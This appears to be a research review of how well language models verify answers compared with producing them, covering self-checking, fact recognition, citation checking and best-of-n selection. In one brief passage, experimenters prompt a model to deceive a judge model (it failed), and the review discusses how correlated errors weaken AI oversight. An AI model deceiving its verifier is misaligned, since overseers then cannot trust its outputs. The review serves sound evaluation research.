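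There is some evidence that strong models' errors are also harder for readers of their explanations to spot. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) measured how well a model's written justifications help to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. It compared three 7–8B models with four much stronger ones, including DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4. The stronger models did worse, almost entirely because of their wrong answers.

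A model can also have its own blind spots. When Jin and colleagues hid a model's wrong answer about a medical image and had the same model solve the question again, the new answer matched the old one or was compatible with it 79% of the time. Little has changed since 2023 for the small models they tested, which corrected at most 6% of their initially wrong answers in five rounds of checking and revising. Between 67% and 96% of those answers, depending on the dataset, ended up wrong but accepted.

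A different question worked somewhat better. Where the hidden attempt disagreed with an accepted answer, Jin and colleagues had the model report only a visible detail on which the two differed. This overturned 24% of the false acceptances and 12% of the true ones, so the odds that a surviving answer was right rose by about 15%. At least part of the gap had therefore closed because the model was repeating its solution, and a narrower check could recover some of the gap.

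### Training one skill without the other

If checking and producing were the same skill, training either would improve both. Chen and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5B, 3B and 7B parameters. Using known answers, they trained one copy of each model to solve mathematics problems and another to judge its own solutions, rewarding correct verdicts. They then had every copy judge solutions written by a DeepSeek model.

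Training the models to solve problems changed the accuracy of their verdicts by +0.4, −4.6 and +4.4 points, from the smallest model to the largest. Training them to judge solutions changed it by +16.7, +5.9 and +5.0 points. Chen and colleagues conclude that better generation does not bring better verification. The results for the two smaller models support this conclusion, but those for the 7B model do not.

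More surprisingly, copies trained only to judge solutions were about as good at solving problems as copies trained to solve them. Averaged over six benchmarks, the 1.5B model scored 21.7% after learning to judge and 20.2% after learning to solve, while the 7B model scored 38.4% and 38.9%. The 7B copy that had learned to judge also used only about a quarter as many tokens as the one that had learned to solve. Chen and colleagues think it had become better at noticing when a solution was going wrong, and so used fewer tokens on pointless checks. This fits the idea that models can use a checking skill while generating. It also means that a model's size does not determine its gap, since developers can train verification directly.

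Davidson and colleagues taught 150 invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease, to eight open models between 3B and 14B, and tracked how well the models could produce and recognise the right answers during training. The models learned to recognise the right answer before they could produce it, which opened a gap that usually closed with more training. Larger models went through this process faster, while the 3.8B version of Phi-4 still had a gap at the end. The training loss, which developers routinely watch, did not show when the gap opened or closed.

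Later training could reopen the gap. When the models were then trained on unrelated facts, their ability to produce answers they had learned earlier collapsed, but their ability to verify those answers declined more slowly and settled at a higher level, especially in the larger models. When training replaced a fact, the models gave the new answer when asked but accepted both the new and the old one when verifying. An update can therefore improve a model's generation while causing it to accept outdated answers as a verifier.

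These tests supplied the candidate answers, so they measure recognition rather than how much a model gains by filtering its own output. Davidson and colleagues' results for the GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 families also measure recognition. In those families, smaller versions made by distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, had wider gaps between recognising facts and producing them. A smaller model stores fewer facts firmly enough to produce them, but it may still recognise many that it cannot produce. This is compatible with the result that small models have no gap, because below some size recognition fails as well. GPT 5.4 Nano, for example, verified the facts no better than chance. Letting the models reason for longer made no meaningful difference to how well they produced or verified facts overall.

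### Frontier models in 2026

Several studies this year have tested frontier models as verifiers, mostly by having them judge answers from other sources. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to comparing generation and verification. It tested models on writing proofs for university-level problems and on judging 888 proofs that experts had graded. Many of those proofs had been hard for an earlier verifier to judge, so error rates are higher than they would be in ordinary use.

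Kong and colleagues ranked 11 model configurations by how well they wrote and judged proofs, using 31 problems from doctoral qualifying exams that appeared in both tests. The better provers rejected more invalid proofs for the right reasons (a rank correlation of 0.78), but they also tended to accept fewer valid ones (−0.49). Proving skill therefore correlated only weakly with overall judging skill (0.21), and part of the strong provers' advantage at rejecting invalid proofs comes from strictness. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it treated minor omissions or choices of notation as real errors.

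Models with similar ability to prove theorems can differ widely in how well they separate valid proofs from invalid ones. Over all 888 proofs, GPT-5.5 accepted 79% of the valid ones and 27% of the invalid ones, which would triple the odds that an accepted proof is valid. Claude Opus 4.8, also among the best provers, accepted 96% of the valid proofs and 62% of the invalid ones, which multiplies the odds by only about 1.6. The open model gpt-oss-120b has almost the same acceptance rates as Opus, although it solved only 2% of the qualifying-exam problems and Opus solved 40%. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) likewise found smaller open models to be within about 10% of frontier models in balanced accuracy, though they accept more flawed proofs. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) tested self-verification on much smaller models and found that it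 clearly improved with size within the Qwen family, but concluded that size alone does not explain which models are reliable.

Song and colleagues sampled answers from each model and filtered them using that model's own verdicts and those of the other models. None of these studies repeats this with frontier models, so it remains unclear how much a current frontier model gains from checking its own answers, and how much more it would gain if a competing model checked them.

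The second figure depends on whether frontier models make different mistakes, and two studies suggest that models are becoming more alike. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar errors, even after allowing for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they choose the same wrong option more often if they are accurate or come from the same developer. Some of this agreement may be harmless, since some wrong options are nearly right and any good model would tend to choose them.

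Similar errors also limit what a user can gain by adding more verifiers. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the errors of ten model judges and found an average correlation of 0.21 between pairs. For n judges with average correlation r, the usual formula for the equivalent number of independent judges is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

With ten judges, this gives 10 / 2.89, or about 3.5, the figure Hossain and colleagues report. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this figure above 1/r, or about five.

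Even with a correlation of 0.21, one model can still catch many errors that another misses. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro check whether AI agents had met a list of requirements. Their errors overlapped by only 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks. The errors were not quite independent. If overlap means the errors that two verifiers share as a fraction of all the errors either makes, two independent verifiers that are each wrong 20% of the time would overlap by 11%. Still, most errors were made by only one of the three models. On coding tasks, GPT-5.4 was strict and often treated optional conditions as requirements, while the other two sometimes overlooked missing steps. On research tasks, GPT-5.4 became permissive and Claude stayed strict, so a pairing that works well on one kind of task may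 not suit another.

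## How the gap depends on the kind of task

Davidson and colleagues sort generation-verification gaps by where they come from. Computational gaps come from how much computation search takes, and factual gaps from the difference between recognizing a fact and recalling it. An aesthetic gap exists when a model can tell good writing from bad but can't write as well itself. The gap in school mathematics is mostly computational, while specialist questions tend to mix facts with reasoning. The measured gaps differ greatly between these tasks, and the differences don't always match what theory predicts.

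### Puzzles and mathematics

Sudoku ought to show a large gap. Song and colleagues used a 4-by-4 version, in which every row, column and 2-by-2 box must contain the numbers 1 to 4. Checking a filled grid means looking at twelve groups of four numbers and making sure that the given numbers are still in place. They gave their base models 288 puzzles, each with one solution, and let them reason in writing both when solving and when checking. These are the results for Qwen-2:

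| Model size | Correct solutions | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.7% | −0.1 |
| 1.5B | 0.6% | 0.0 |
| 7B | 2.1% | −0.1 |
| 72B | 8.8% | +17.0 |

On Sudoku, filtering nearly tripled Qwen-2 72B's accuracy, to about 26%, but did not help the smaller Qwen-2 models. In other model families, too, only the largest models gained, such as Qwen-1.5 72B and Llama 3.1 70B. On school arithmetic, Qwen-2 72B gained 2.3 points and the 1.5B model gained 2.8. The gap was therefore much larger on Sudoku, but it appeared only in much more capable models. Part of the difference in size arose because Qwen-2 72B had more room to improve on Sudoku, where it failed 91% of its attempts.

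After seeing the results, Song and colleagues suggest that most models had trained on many examples of checked mathematics but few of checked Sudoku, so only the largest could reason through the check. The result is also weaker evidence for the argument from search than it looks. A 4-by-4 grid has only 288 valid fillings, which a program could run through in an instant, so the gap reflects the models' poor searching more than the difficulty of the search.

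Lu and colleagues compared nine tasks. Verification helped most on Sudoku, 3SAT (a logic puzzle that asks for true-or-false values satisfying a list of conditions), school arithmetic and AIME, a math competition for high-school students. It helped less on common sense, graduate-level science and two sets of academic questions. These differences mattered mainly when models checked each other, because self-verification helped little on any task. When models checked each other, they also gained more on tasks they solved more often. AIME did not fit this pattern, perhaps because some models had been trained on similar problems.

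Multiplying matrices, or tables of numbers, also fell in the group with lower gains. It is as mechanical as solving a puzzle, but Lu and colleagues say that checking a product offers no shortcut. The test with random zeros and ones described earlier is a shortcut, but it saves little on small matrices. Multiplying two 3-by-3 matrices takes 27 multiplications. Three rounds of the random test take just as many and can still miss one wrong product in eight.

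Lu and colleagues conclude that checking an answer to a knowledge question requires the same knowledge as giving one. The question format may also reduce the gap, because the knowledge benchmarks are multiple-choice tests and the others are not. Suppose a verifier solves each question itself and accepts the generator's answer if the two match, and both are right 60% of the time, independently. If the question is open-ended and wrong answers vary widely, they almost never agree on a wrong answer, so nearly every accepted answer is correct. If there are four options, they choose the same wrong one in a third of the cases where both are wrong, and only 87% of accepted answers are correct. The gain falls from 40 points to 27, although the verifier solves questions equally well in both cases. A fairer comparison would use knowledge questions without answer options.

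### Learning, forgetting and replacing a fact

Song and colleagues tested factual recall with 3,610 open questions from the Natural Questions benchmark. Qwen-2's accuracy rose from 6.5% at 0.5B parameters to 41.5% at 72B, but the gap stayed below one point at every size. They argue that a model can answer such a question only if its training included the fact, so verification adds little.

Davidson and colleagues tested this by teaching invented facts to eight open models, which let them control what the models had seen. The facts covered six subjects, including medicine, politics and religion, with 25 facts in each. One is that a drug called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. They wrote ten differently worded sentences for each fact and trained the models only on these statements, not on questions. The models were Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2, each in one version with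 3B or 4B parameters and another with 11B to 14B.

After every pass through the training data, they asked each model to name the cure, to judge the right cure and to judge a wrong one. They worded the yes-or-no questions two ways, asking whether the answer was correct and whether it was incorrect, so that a model could not score well just by agreeing. They also asked whether Hoibalbali cures malaria, in case the models had only learned to say yes to a new word. Accuracy on these control questions stayed close to its starting level.

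Recognition came before recall in every model and in nearly every subject. At one stage, models judged answers with accuracy well above chance but produced almost none of them. This contradicts the idea that a model either has a fact or lacks it.

The models then trained on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts derived from Wikipedia. Recognition of the invented facts survived this better than recall, and it levelled off higher in models that had kept training on those facts for up to twelve more passes before the switch. The loss on the original sentences, which measures how poorly a model predicts them, rose as recall collapsed. It kept rising after recognition had settled, so it was a poor guide to what the models could still recognise.

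Finally, Davidson and colleagues changed the answer in every training sentence about a fact. The models then gave the new answer but accepted both the old and new answers as correct, because the training data never stated that the old one was now wrong. Much real news has the same form. A report may name a new minister without stating that the previous one has left.

### Facts that frontier models half know

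Davidson and colleagues tested whether commercial models behave the same way, using the GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 families and records from 2002 to 2024. The records were closing values of the S&P 500 share index, which many outlets report; NBA basketball scores, which fewer report; and winning lottery numbers, which attract little lasting attention. The models could neither produce nor recognise the answers for the oldest and most obscure records. They could recognise answers with more coverage, and could also produce those with more still. For lottery numbers, they never fully reached this last stage in any year.

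The basketball games from around 2013 fall in the middle. Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about the score of one of these games, and Alice is right. GPT 5.4, as described earlier, produces the right score half the time, accepts 80% of true scores and rejects 88% of false ones. If its errors on the two claims are independent, there are four outcomes:

| | Rejects Bob's score | Accepts Bob's score |
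|---|---|---|
| Accepts Alice's score | 70.4% | 9.6% |
| Rejects Alice's score | 17.6% | 2.4% |

The model's verdicts settle 73% of disputes, 97% of them in Alice's favor. The other 27% remain unresolved because the model accepts both scores or neither. So the model is much more useful for deciding between two claims than for supplying the score.

This advantage doesn't extend to the whole test. The table below shows averages over the three kinds of record, with the models on low reasoning effort. The last column corrects for guessing as before, on a scale of 0 to 100.

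| Model | Produces the fact | Accepts true claims | Rejects false claims | Verification corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 82% | 64% | 46 |
| GPT 5.4 Mini | 30% | 71% | 54% | 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 82% | 83% | 65 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 89% | 75% | 64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 78% | 56% | 34 |

After this correction, the models recognise about as many facts as they produce. The wider gaps that Davidson and colleagues report for smaller, distilled models also disappear, because they were calculated from the uncorrected rates. Recognition still leads production for basketball games around 2013, by 68 to 50, so the models must produce more than they recognise for some other records. One reason may be that the false share prices differed from the true ones by at most about 2%, which probably made them hard to reject. The factual gap in frontier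 models seems real but limited to moderately familiar facts.

More reasoning mostly made the GPT models more likely to accept claims, whether true or false. At medium effort, GPT 5.4 Mini accepted 91% of true claims, up from 71%, but rejected only 43% of false ones, down from 54%.

Davidson and colleagues also looked for traces of replaced facts, using the weekly Billboard chart of popular songs. They asked whether a song had held a certain rank in a certain week, when it had really held that rank in a nearby week. The odds that GPT 5.4 rejected such a claim were about 40% lower than for a random top-ten song, and the effect was strongest for adjacent weeks. This resembles what happened to the invented facts after an update, but it could also be confusion about dates, because a song from the week before is a more plausible error.

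### Why Natural Questions showed no gap

Davidson and colleagues think the models in Song and colleagues' test had been trained on the relevant facts so often that the gap had already closed. This can't be the whole explanation, since even the 72B model answered most of the questions incorrectly. Exposure could still account for the result if the model had learned some of the facts well and had barely been trained on the others, with few in between.

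The two studies also measured different things, because Davidson and colleagues supplied the candidate answers, while Song and colleagues had each model filter its own. Filtering can only help on questions where some of the model's samples are right and others wrong. A model's answers probably vary less from sample to sample when it recalls a fact than when it does a long calculation, where it can slip at any step, but neither study reports this comparison.

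A model may also find its own wrong answers more convincing than those made by experimenters, who created the false basketball scores by changing true ones by up to ten points. If GPT 5.4 rejected its own wrong scores as reliably as it rejected these, filtering would raise its accuracy from 50% to 87%. Filtering would add nothing if it accepted its own wrong scores as often as true ones, which it accepts 80% of the time. The balanced accuracy of 84% is compatible with both outcomes. Davidson and colleagues define a measure for a model judging its own answers but leave the test to later work.

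Jiang and colleagues showed that a model's success at picking the best of its own answers depends heavily on what the wrong answers are. In a variant of their test, they kept the same questions and models but changed the wrong answers. For trivia, they replaced the wrong answers with correct answers to other questions, so a question about a city might come with a person's name. The models' picks then beat random choice by a wide margin. For arithmetic, they multiplied or divided the wrong answers by 100, and the picks also improved.

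Two older models, Flan-T5 XXL and Flan-UL2, still gained 5.8 and 4.2 points on the trivia questions by checking their own answers. Jiang and colleagues suspect it helped that these models, unlike most language models, were not initially trained only to predict the next word. But their training data also differed from that of the other models, so the cause is uncertain.

### Checking citations

Language models sometimes invent references. An audit of the 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, found fabricated references in 53 of them. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tests how well models can tell such references from real ones. Its benchmark has 2,526 entries and covers 14 kinds of error, from invented identifiers to titles that differ from a real one by a word or two. The models do not have to produce references, so the benchmark measures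 only verification.

As in earlier sections, T is the share of real references that a verifier accepts, and F is the share of faulty references it accepts. The table's last column assumes that 2% of references are faulty, which Kim and colleagues consider realistic for a conference.

| Verifier | T | F | T/F | Rejected references that are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 52% | 1.8 | 16% |
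| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84% | 8% | 10 | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 | 59% | 16% | 3.6 | 4% |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 52% | 3% | 16 | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 30% | 9% | 3.3 | 3% |

The best verifier depends on the use. A writer who filters a chatbot's suggestions wants the accepted references to be real and can tolerate losing some good ones. T/F is the relevant measure for this purpose, and GPT-5.1 with database searches ranks first on it. A conference that screens submissions has to examine every rejected reference, and each mistaken rejection casts suspicion on an author. Gemini 2.5 Pro is the best of the five for this purpose, although it accepts half of the faulty references and five out of six of its rejections are mistaken.

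Searching databases cut GPT-5.1's false acceptances from 16% to 3%, but the model tended to reject a reference as soon as one database lacked it, even though each database covers only part of the literature. Kim and colleagues did better by first running a program that compares each reference with bibliographic records, then sending only the unclear cases to Claude Sonnet 4.6. This combination caught 99% of the faulty references and rejected 4% of the real ones. They treat these results as an upper limit on performance because they developed the program alongside the benchmark.

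Models most often missed swapped author lists and slightly altered titles, which a checker can detect only by knowing the exact record. Familiarity with the paper also mattered. GPT-5.1 rejected 41% of real references in the main test, but 76% of those from 2024 and 2025, many of them too recent for its training data. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, which have later training data, showed no such rise. They may have remembered the papers or may be better at judging unfamiliar ones.

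In the GPT 5.4 tests, models tended to accept what they did not know, whereas here most tended to reject it. The instructions probably explain some of the difference. When Kim and colleagues reworded their instructions, the share of real references that a given model rejected changed by 10 to 37 percentage points, though the ranking of the models hardly changed.

### Specialist reasoning

*Compartmentalised Agentic Reasoning for Clinical NLI* (Jullien, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 could decide if a statement followed from a passage about a clinical trial, contradicted it or did neither. For example, a passage reporting that patients improved after a treatment does not show that the treatment worked unless there was a comparison group. In earlier work on the same kinds of problem, models knew nearly all the relevant medical facts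 and could recognise both sound and faulty reasoning, but did badly when they had to draw the conclusions themselves.

This looks like a gap in which the model has the knowledge but doesn't apply it unprompted. To exploit it, Jullien and colleagues had a model identify the type of inference, solve the problem by a procedure written for that type, check the solution against the procedure and correct it. The verifiers almost always caught violations, and the whole system raised performance by up to 42 points.

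Much of that improvement may come from the written procedures, which the solving step also received. Comparing a solution with an explicit rule is much easier than judging it without one, and most of the remaining failures arose where the model had to decide which rule applied. The test had only 80 items, all built from templates, but it suggests that specialist problems can have a large gap when experts have written down what counts as a good answer. Verification helped less on the science questions in Lu and colleagues' comparison, which came with no such rules.

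### Matters of taste

Poems and summaries have no answer key, so a gap exists only relative to someone's preferences. The best evidence of a gap is the summarisation experiment described earlier, in which a reward model trained on human comparisons helped to train a model that wrote better summaries. Results have been worse when models evaluate their own outputs. When Jiang and colleagues had models choose the best of their own replies to open-ended requests, GPT-4 scored the chosen replies an average of 0.06 points out of ten lower than random ones.

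They also had models revise their own work and then choose between the old and new versions. The models preferred the revision 47% to 59% of the time, depending on the task. Many revisions pushed a single feature further without making the text better. For example, models kept lengthening variable names when asked to make code more readable, and kept adding praise when asked to make a review more positive.

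Model judges also differ in how generously they score. In *Understanding AI Evaluation Patterns* (2025), three OpenAI models rated 762 image descriptions using identical criteria. The average score was 73% from GPT-4o-mini, 69% from GPT-4o and 65% from GPT-5. Without human ratings, it is unclear whether GPT-5 found more faults or was just harsher. Lowering every score by the same amount would not change which of several answers ranks highest, but it could change which ones reach a fixed pass mark. The theoretical prediction that gaps are largest in creative work therefore still has little direct support, except in models trained on human preferences.

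### When models produce better than they judge

West, Lu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *The Generative AI Paradox* that language models might have the opposite of the expected gap. They argued that models learn to produce expert-like work without the understanding a person would need to produce it. Their claim compares models with people, and implies that if a model and a person write equally good answers, the person should be better at judging such answers. This could be true even if the model judges answers more accurately than it writes them.

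One study tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 13 sets of language tasks, including dialogue, summaries and common sense. Crowd workers rated the written answers, and in a separate test the models and people picked the right answer from several options. On 10 of the 13 sets, at least one of the models wrote better answers than people but chose less accurately, and on 7 both did. The two tests had different standards, however. The workers could accept many different written answers, but only one option was right in the choosing test. This favours writing over choosing, for people as well as models.

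GPT-4's accuracy again depended heavily on the wrong options. On news summaries, it chose correctly every time when the alternatives were about something else, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong. People did well in both cases. West and colleagues also asked models questions about text they had just written. GPT-4 wrote a story in which three friends spent years sketching designs for a house, and then answered that they had sketched only one design. West and colleagues assumed, without testing it, that people could answer such questions about their own stories almost perfectly.

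Jiang and colleagues' results a year later suggest that a reversal on these tasks was a weakness of particular early models, and that the gap was usually close to zero. On average, models again picked answers that were worse than random ones, by 0.8 points in arithmetic and 1.0 points in trivia, but a few old models account for both averages. In trivia, Llama-2 7B lost 17 points, while the other 13 models gained an average of 0.2. In arithmetic, the three Llama-2 chat models lost between 3 and 6 points each, while the other 11 models gained an average of 0.3. The strongest models, including GPT-4-turbo, mostly gained a little.

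*RefusalBench* (2025) tested how models judge their own work. Models wrote flawed questions, for instance by adding a contradiction or removing necessary information, and then models checked whether each question contained the intended flaw. On one of the two datasets, models passed 91% of their own questions, while other models passed 82% of similar questions. Claude Sonnet 4 was an exception, passing 76% of its own questions while other models passed 97% of them. A higher pass rate for a model's own questions suggests leniency, but these rates alone can't show which verdicts were right.

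The clearest recent reversal of the gap comes from a study in which Davidson and colleagues replaced invented facts in language models. If a user asked one of the updated models for a cure, it would give the current answer, but it would probably mark an outdated leaflet as correct if asked to check it.

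## Choosing the best of many answers

In best-of-n selection, a generator model samples n answers to a question, a verifier scores each one, and the system returns the highest-scoring answer. Majority voting uses no verifier and returns the most common final answer.

Selection can succeed only if a correct answer is among the samples. Coverage, or pass@k, is the share of questions for which at least one of k samples is correct. A perfect verifier would reach this accuracy. The gap between coverage and the accuracy of the selected answers is the share of questions for which the generator produced a correct answer but the verifier did not select it.

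Experimenters estimate coverage by sampling more answers than they need. If C of N samples are correct, the chance that k of them, drawn at random, include a correct one is

1 − (N − C choose k) / (N choose k).

With 10 samples, 2 of them correct, coverage for k = 3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%.

### Plenty of right answers, few of them chosen

The gap between coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, and the accuracy of the selected answers can become very large. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer 128 competition problems from MATH up to 10,000 times each. Coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.4% with 10,000. Over the same range, the largest gain in accuracy from voting or reward models was from 40.5% to 41.4%. With 10,000 samples, the model produced no correct answer for less than 2% of the problems,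 and for another 57% it produced a correct answer that was not selected.

Results were much better where a program could check the answers. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports from software projects, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system at the time fixed 43% with one attempt. Making several attempts could also save money. Five attempts per bug with DeepSeek's model fixed 29.6% of the bugs for $10.80 in total, while one attempt with GPT-4o fixed 24% for $39.

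However, the 56% measures coverage, meaning that a bug counted as fixed if any of the 250 attempts passed the project's own tests. Programmers had written the decisive tests alongside the real fix, so someone with an unsolved bug usually doesn't have such tests yet.

Coverage can also include lucky guesses. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 200 random guesses would include the right one 18% of the time. Brown and colleagues found that Pythia-160M, a tiny model that solved 0.27% of MATH problems in one attempt, covered 57% of them in 10,000 attempts. A verifier should reject a right answer reached through nonsensical reasoning, so the gap between coverage and the accuracy of the answers it selects can make a verifier look worse than it is.

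### The ceiling on resampling

A system can also keep sampling until the verifier accepts an answer. A rejected attempt doesn't change the odds for the next one, so the chance of ending with a right answer is the share of accepted answers that are correct. With p, T and F as before, this is

pT / (pT + (1 − p)F).

Unlimited sampling raises the system's accuracy to this value but no higher, and the value is below 100% whenever F is above zero. For example, the generator in the first section that was right 5% of the time can never exceed 13.6% with its verifier, so a model that is right 20% of the time on its first attempt will always be more accurate.

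Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan found such ceilings on HumanEval and MBPP, another set of short programming tasks, in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024). Like Iyengar, they used the original tests as the verifier and extended tests as ground truth. Even with unlimited attempts, many of the weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, because too many of their programs that passed the original tests were wrong.

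This is consistent with Iyengar's finding that the original HumanEval tests pass a larger share of wrong programs from a strong model than from a weak one, because the weak model writes many more wrong programs. Suppose Vicuna-7B is right 10% of the time and GPT-4o 85%, and the tests pass every right program. With Iyengar's values of F (1.5% for Vicuna and 31% for GPT-4o), 88% of Vicuna's accepted programs would be right, compared with 95% of GPT-4o's.

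The ceiling applies to each question separately. Across a mix of easy and hard questions, accepted answers also become less accurate with each attempt, because most of the easy questions are finished early and the remaining ones are mainly hard. Suppose the generator gets an easy question right 90% of the time and a hard one right 10% of the time, with T = 0.9 and F = 0.3 on both. Of the answers the verifier accepts on the first attempt, 75% are correct, compared with 51% on the second and 34% on the third. If the system keeps trying until the verifier accepts an answer to every question, its overall accuracy is 61%.

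More attempts can therefore do harm even when compute is unlimited. If a wrong answer does c times as much damage as a right one does good, another attempt is worthwhile only if an answer accepted on that attempt has a better than c/(1 + c) chance of being right. For c = 4, this is 80%. Stroebl and colleagues found that at this ratio the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four of the Llama and Code Llama models they examined, and that at high enough ratios it was zero. Much of the effect came from tasks with poor tests, so better tests would increase the number of useful attempts, and a proof checker that never accepts a wrong proof would remove the limit.

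### How much a correlated verifier obtains

Best-of-n selection uses more information than resampling, because it compares scores instead of taking the first acceptable answer. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, analyse it with a simple model. Each answer has a true quality G and a verifier's score P, both scaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If they follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, then

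G = ρP + √(1 − ρ²) Z,

where Z is noise unrelated to the score. Picking the highest score leaves the average of Z at zero, so the expected quality of the selected answer is ρ times the expected highest score. A perfect verifier has ρ = 1. Any other verifier obtains a fraction ρ of the perfect verifier's gain, whatever the number of samples.

With 10 samples, a perfect verifier gains 1.54 standard deviations and one with ρ = 0.5 gains 0.77. The weaker verifier needs about 570 samples to match the perfect one's gain from 10. Reddy M and Karmakar also give an approximation for large N, in which an imperfect verifier needs N^(1/ρ²) samples to match a perfect one with N. In this example it gives 10,000, far more than the 570 needed.

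The model assumes that the samples are independent and that ρ describes answers to the same question, not answers pooled over many questions. It also assumes that the link between score and quality is the same at the top of the range as in the middle. This last assumption is the riskiest, because selection from 1,000 samples depends almost entirely on the few with the highest scores.

Reddy M and Karmakar found that the rule's predictions could be too high or too low. In an artificial programming task, a verifier with ρ of about 0.5 reached only 32% of a perfect verifier's reward with 4,096 samples. When language models judged real code, judges with ρ of about 0.12 reached 74% with 32 samples. These percentages compare total reward, not the gain from selection, so the 74% includes accuracy that the generator already had. A version of the model based on ranks predicted the real judges' results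 much better, with a median error of about 4%. This makes sense, since only the order of the scores affects which answer is chosen.

### When selection finds the verifier's mistakes

In the correlation model, more samples always help, though by less and less. Real verifiers can do worse, because the highest-scoring answer may be the one the verifier overrates most. Suppose one sample in 1,000 is a wrong answer that the verifier scores above every right one. Such an answer appears about 1% of the time among 10 samples, 63% of the time among 1,000, and almost always among 5,000. Testing the verifier on a few hundred random answers would probably miss the flaw.

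Reddy M and Karmakar produced this effect in a small experiment. The task was to find a hidden program made of four arithmetic steps, such as "add 1" or "square", and the reward was the share of eight test inputs on which a candidate gave the right output. One verifier ran the programs. The other learned to predict the reward from which steps a program contained and which steps followed each other. The average reward for a single sample was 0.08. Using the verifier that ran the programs to choose among 2,048 samples raised this to 0.83. With the learned verifier, the reward peaked at around 512 samples and then fell back to 0.10, while the verifier's scores kept rising. In a larger version of the task, rewards levelled off instead of falling.

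They also had a recent model write programs for MBPP and HumanEval and had other models judge them. As the number of samples grew, selection by the weaker judge fell further behind selection by running the tests, while a stronger judge held up better. Prompting a model to deceive the judge didn't work, but ordinary samples included wrong programs that the judge rated highly. When the experimenters picked these out, the gap between score and reward was 0.53. Selection can therefore go wrong even when the generator isn't trying to fool the verifier.

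Di, Ji and colleagues (2025) prove in *Best-of-Majority* that best-of-n selection can get worse as the number of samples increases, even if the reward model's average error is small. They propose discarding answers that rarely appear among the samples and choosing the highest-scoring of the rest. This protects against rare mistakes by the reward model but also discards rare correct answers.

*Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi, 2025) gives an example where discarding rare answers would have removed the correct one. The researchers sampled 200 answers from Gemini 1.5 Pro to an AIME problem whose answer is 601. Of these, 124 gave the answer 1 and only one gave 601. Majority voting chose 1, and more samples would not have helped, since voting settles on the most common answer. When the model checked its own solutions, it scored the correct one 0.98 and the highest-scoring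 wrong one 0.76. Discarding rare answers is therefore a good idea only when the wrong answers that the verifier scores highest are rarer than the correct ones.

### Combining weak verifiers

Averaging the scores of several verifiers can reduce their mistakes, but it gives bad verifiers as much influence as good ones. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* presents Weaver, which weights the scores of 33 open reward models and model judges, with up to 72 billion parameters, by their estimated reliability. It estimates reliability mostly from how often the verifiers agree, and needs correct labels for only 1% of the data.

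Weaver first turns the scores into yes-or-no verdicts and drops the least useful verifiers. It then assumes that, once one knows whether an answer is right, the verdicts are independent of each other. Under this assumption, any two verifiers i and j satisfy

share both accept − (share i accepts × share j accepts) = p(1 − p)(Tᵢ − Fᵢ)(Tⱼ − Fⱼ).

The left side of the equation can be measured without labels, and the small labelled set supplies p. Suppose right and wrong answers are equally common and two verifiers both have T = 0.9 and F = 0.3, so each accepts 60% of answers. If their verdicts were unrelated to correctness, both would accept the same answer 36% of the time. They actually do so 45% of the time, and the 9-point excess reflects how well they distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Three verifiers form three pairs, which give three equations for the three unknown values of T −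 F. Each verifier's overall acceptance rate then determines its T and F separately. Weaver fits all pairs at once and uses the results to update the odds that an answer is right, multiplying them by T/F for each acceptance and by (1 − T)/(1 − F) for each rejection.

If verifiers share mistakes, the method counts some of their agreement as accuracy. The model judges that Hossain and colleagues studied did share mistakes, so the assumption that verifiers err independently is probably false to some degree. Weaver's results were still strong.

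Zhao and colleagues used a single model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, to both write and check solutions. It wrote 200 solutions to each question and gave up to 50 verdicts on each solution. For each verdict, it rewrote the solution as a theorem with supporting steps and then looked for errors. A solution's score was the average of its verdicts. If the top three solutions scored within 5 points of each other and disagreed on the answer, the model compared them in pairs.

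The first four rows of the table show results for Weaver with 100 samples, and the last four show results for Gemini checking its own solutions. The last column is the improvement over a single answer divided by the improvement a perfect verifier would have achieved.

| Generator and benchmark | One answer | Majority vote | Verifier's choice | Coverage | Distance recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
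| Llama 3.3 70B, MATH500 | 78% | 83% | 93% | 99% | 75% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, GPQA Diamond | 43% | 47% | 72% | 81% | 77% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MMLU College | 83% | 84% | 95% | 96% | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MMLU Pro | 70% | 74% | 90% | 92% | 92% |
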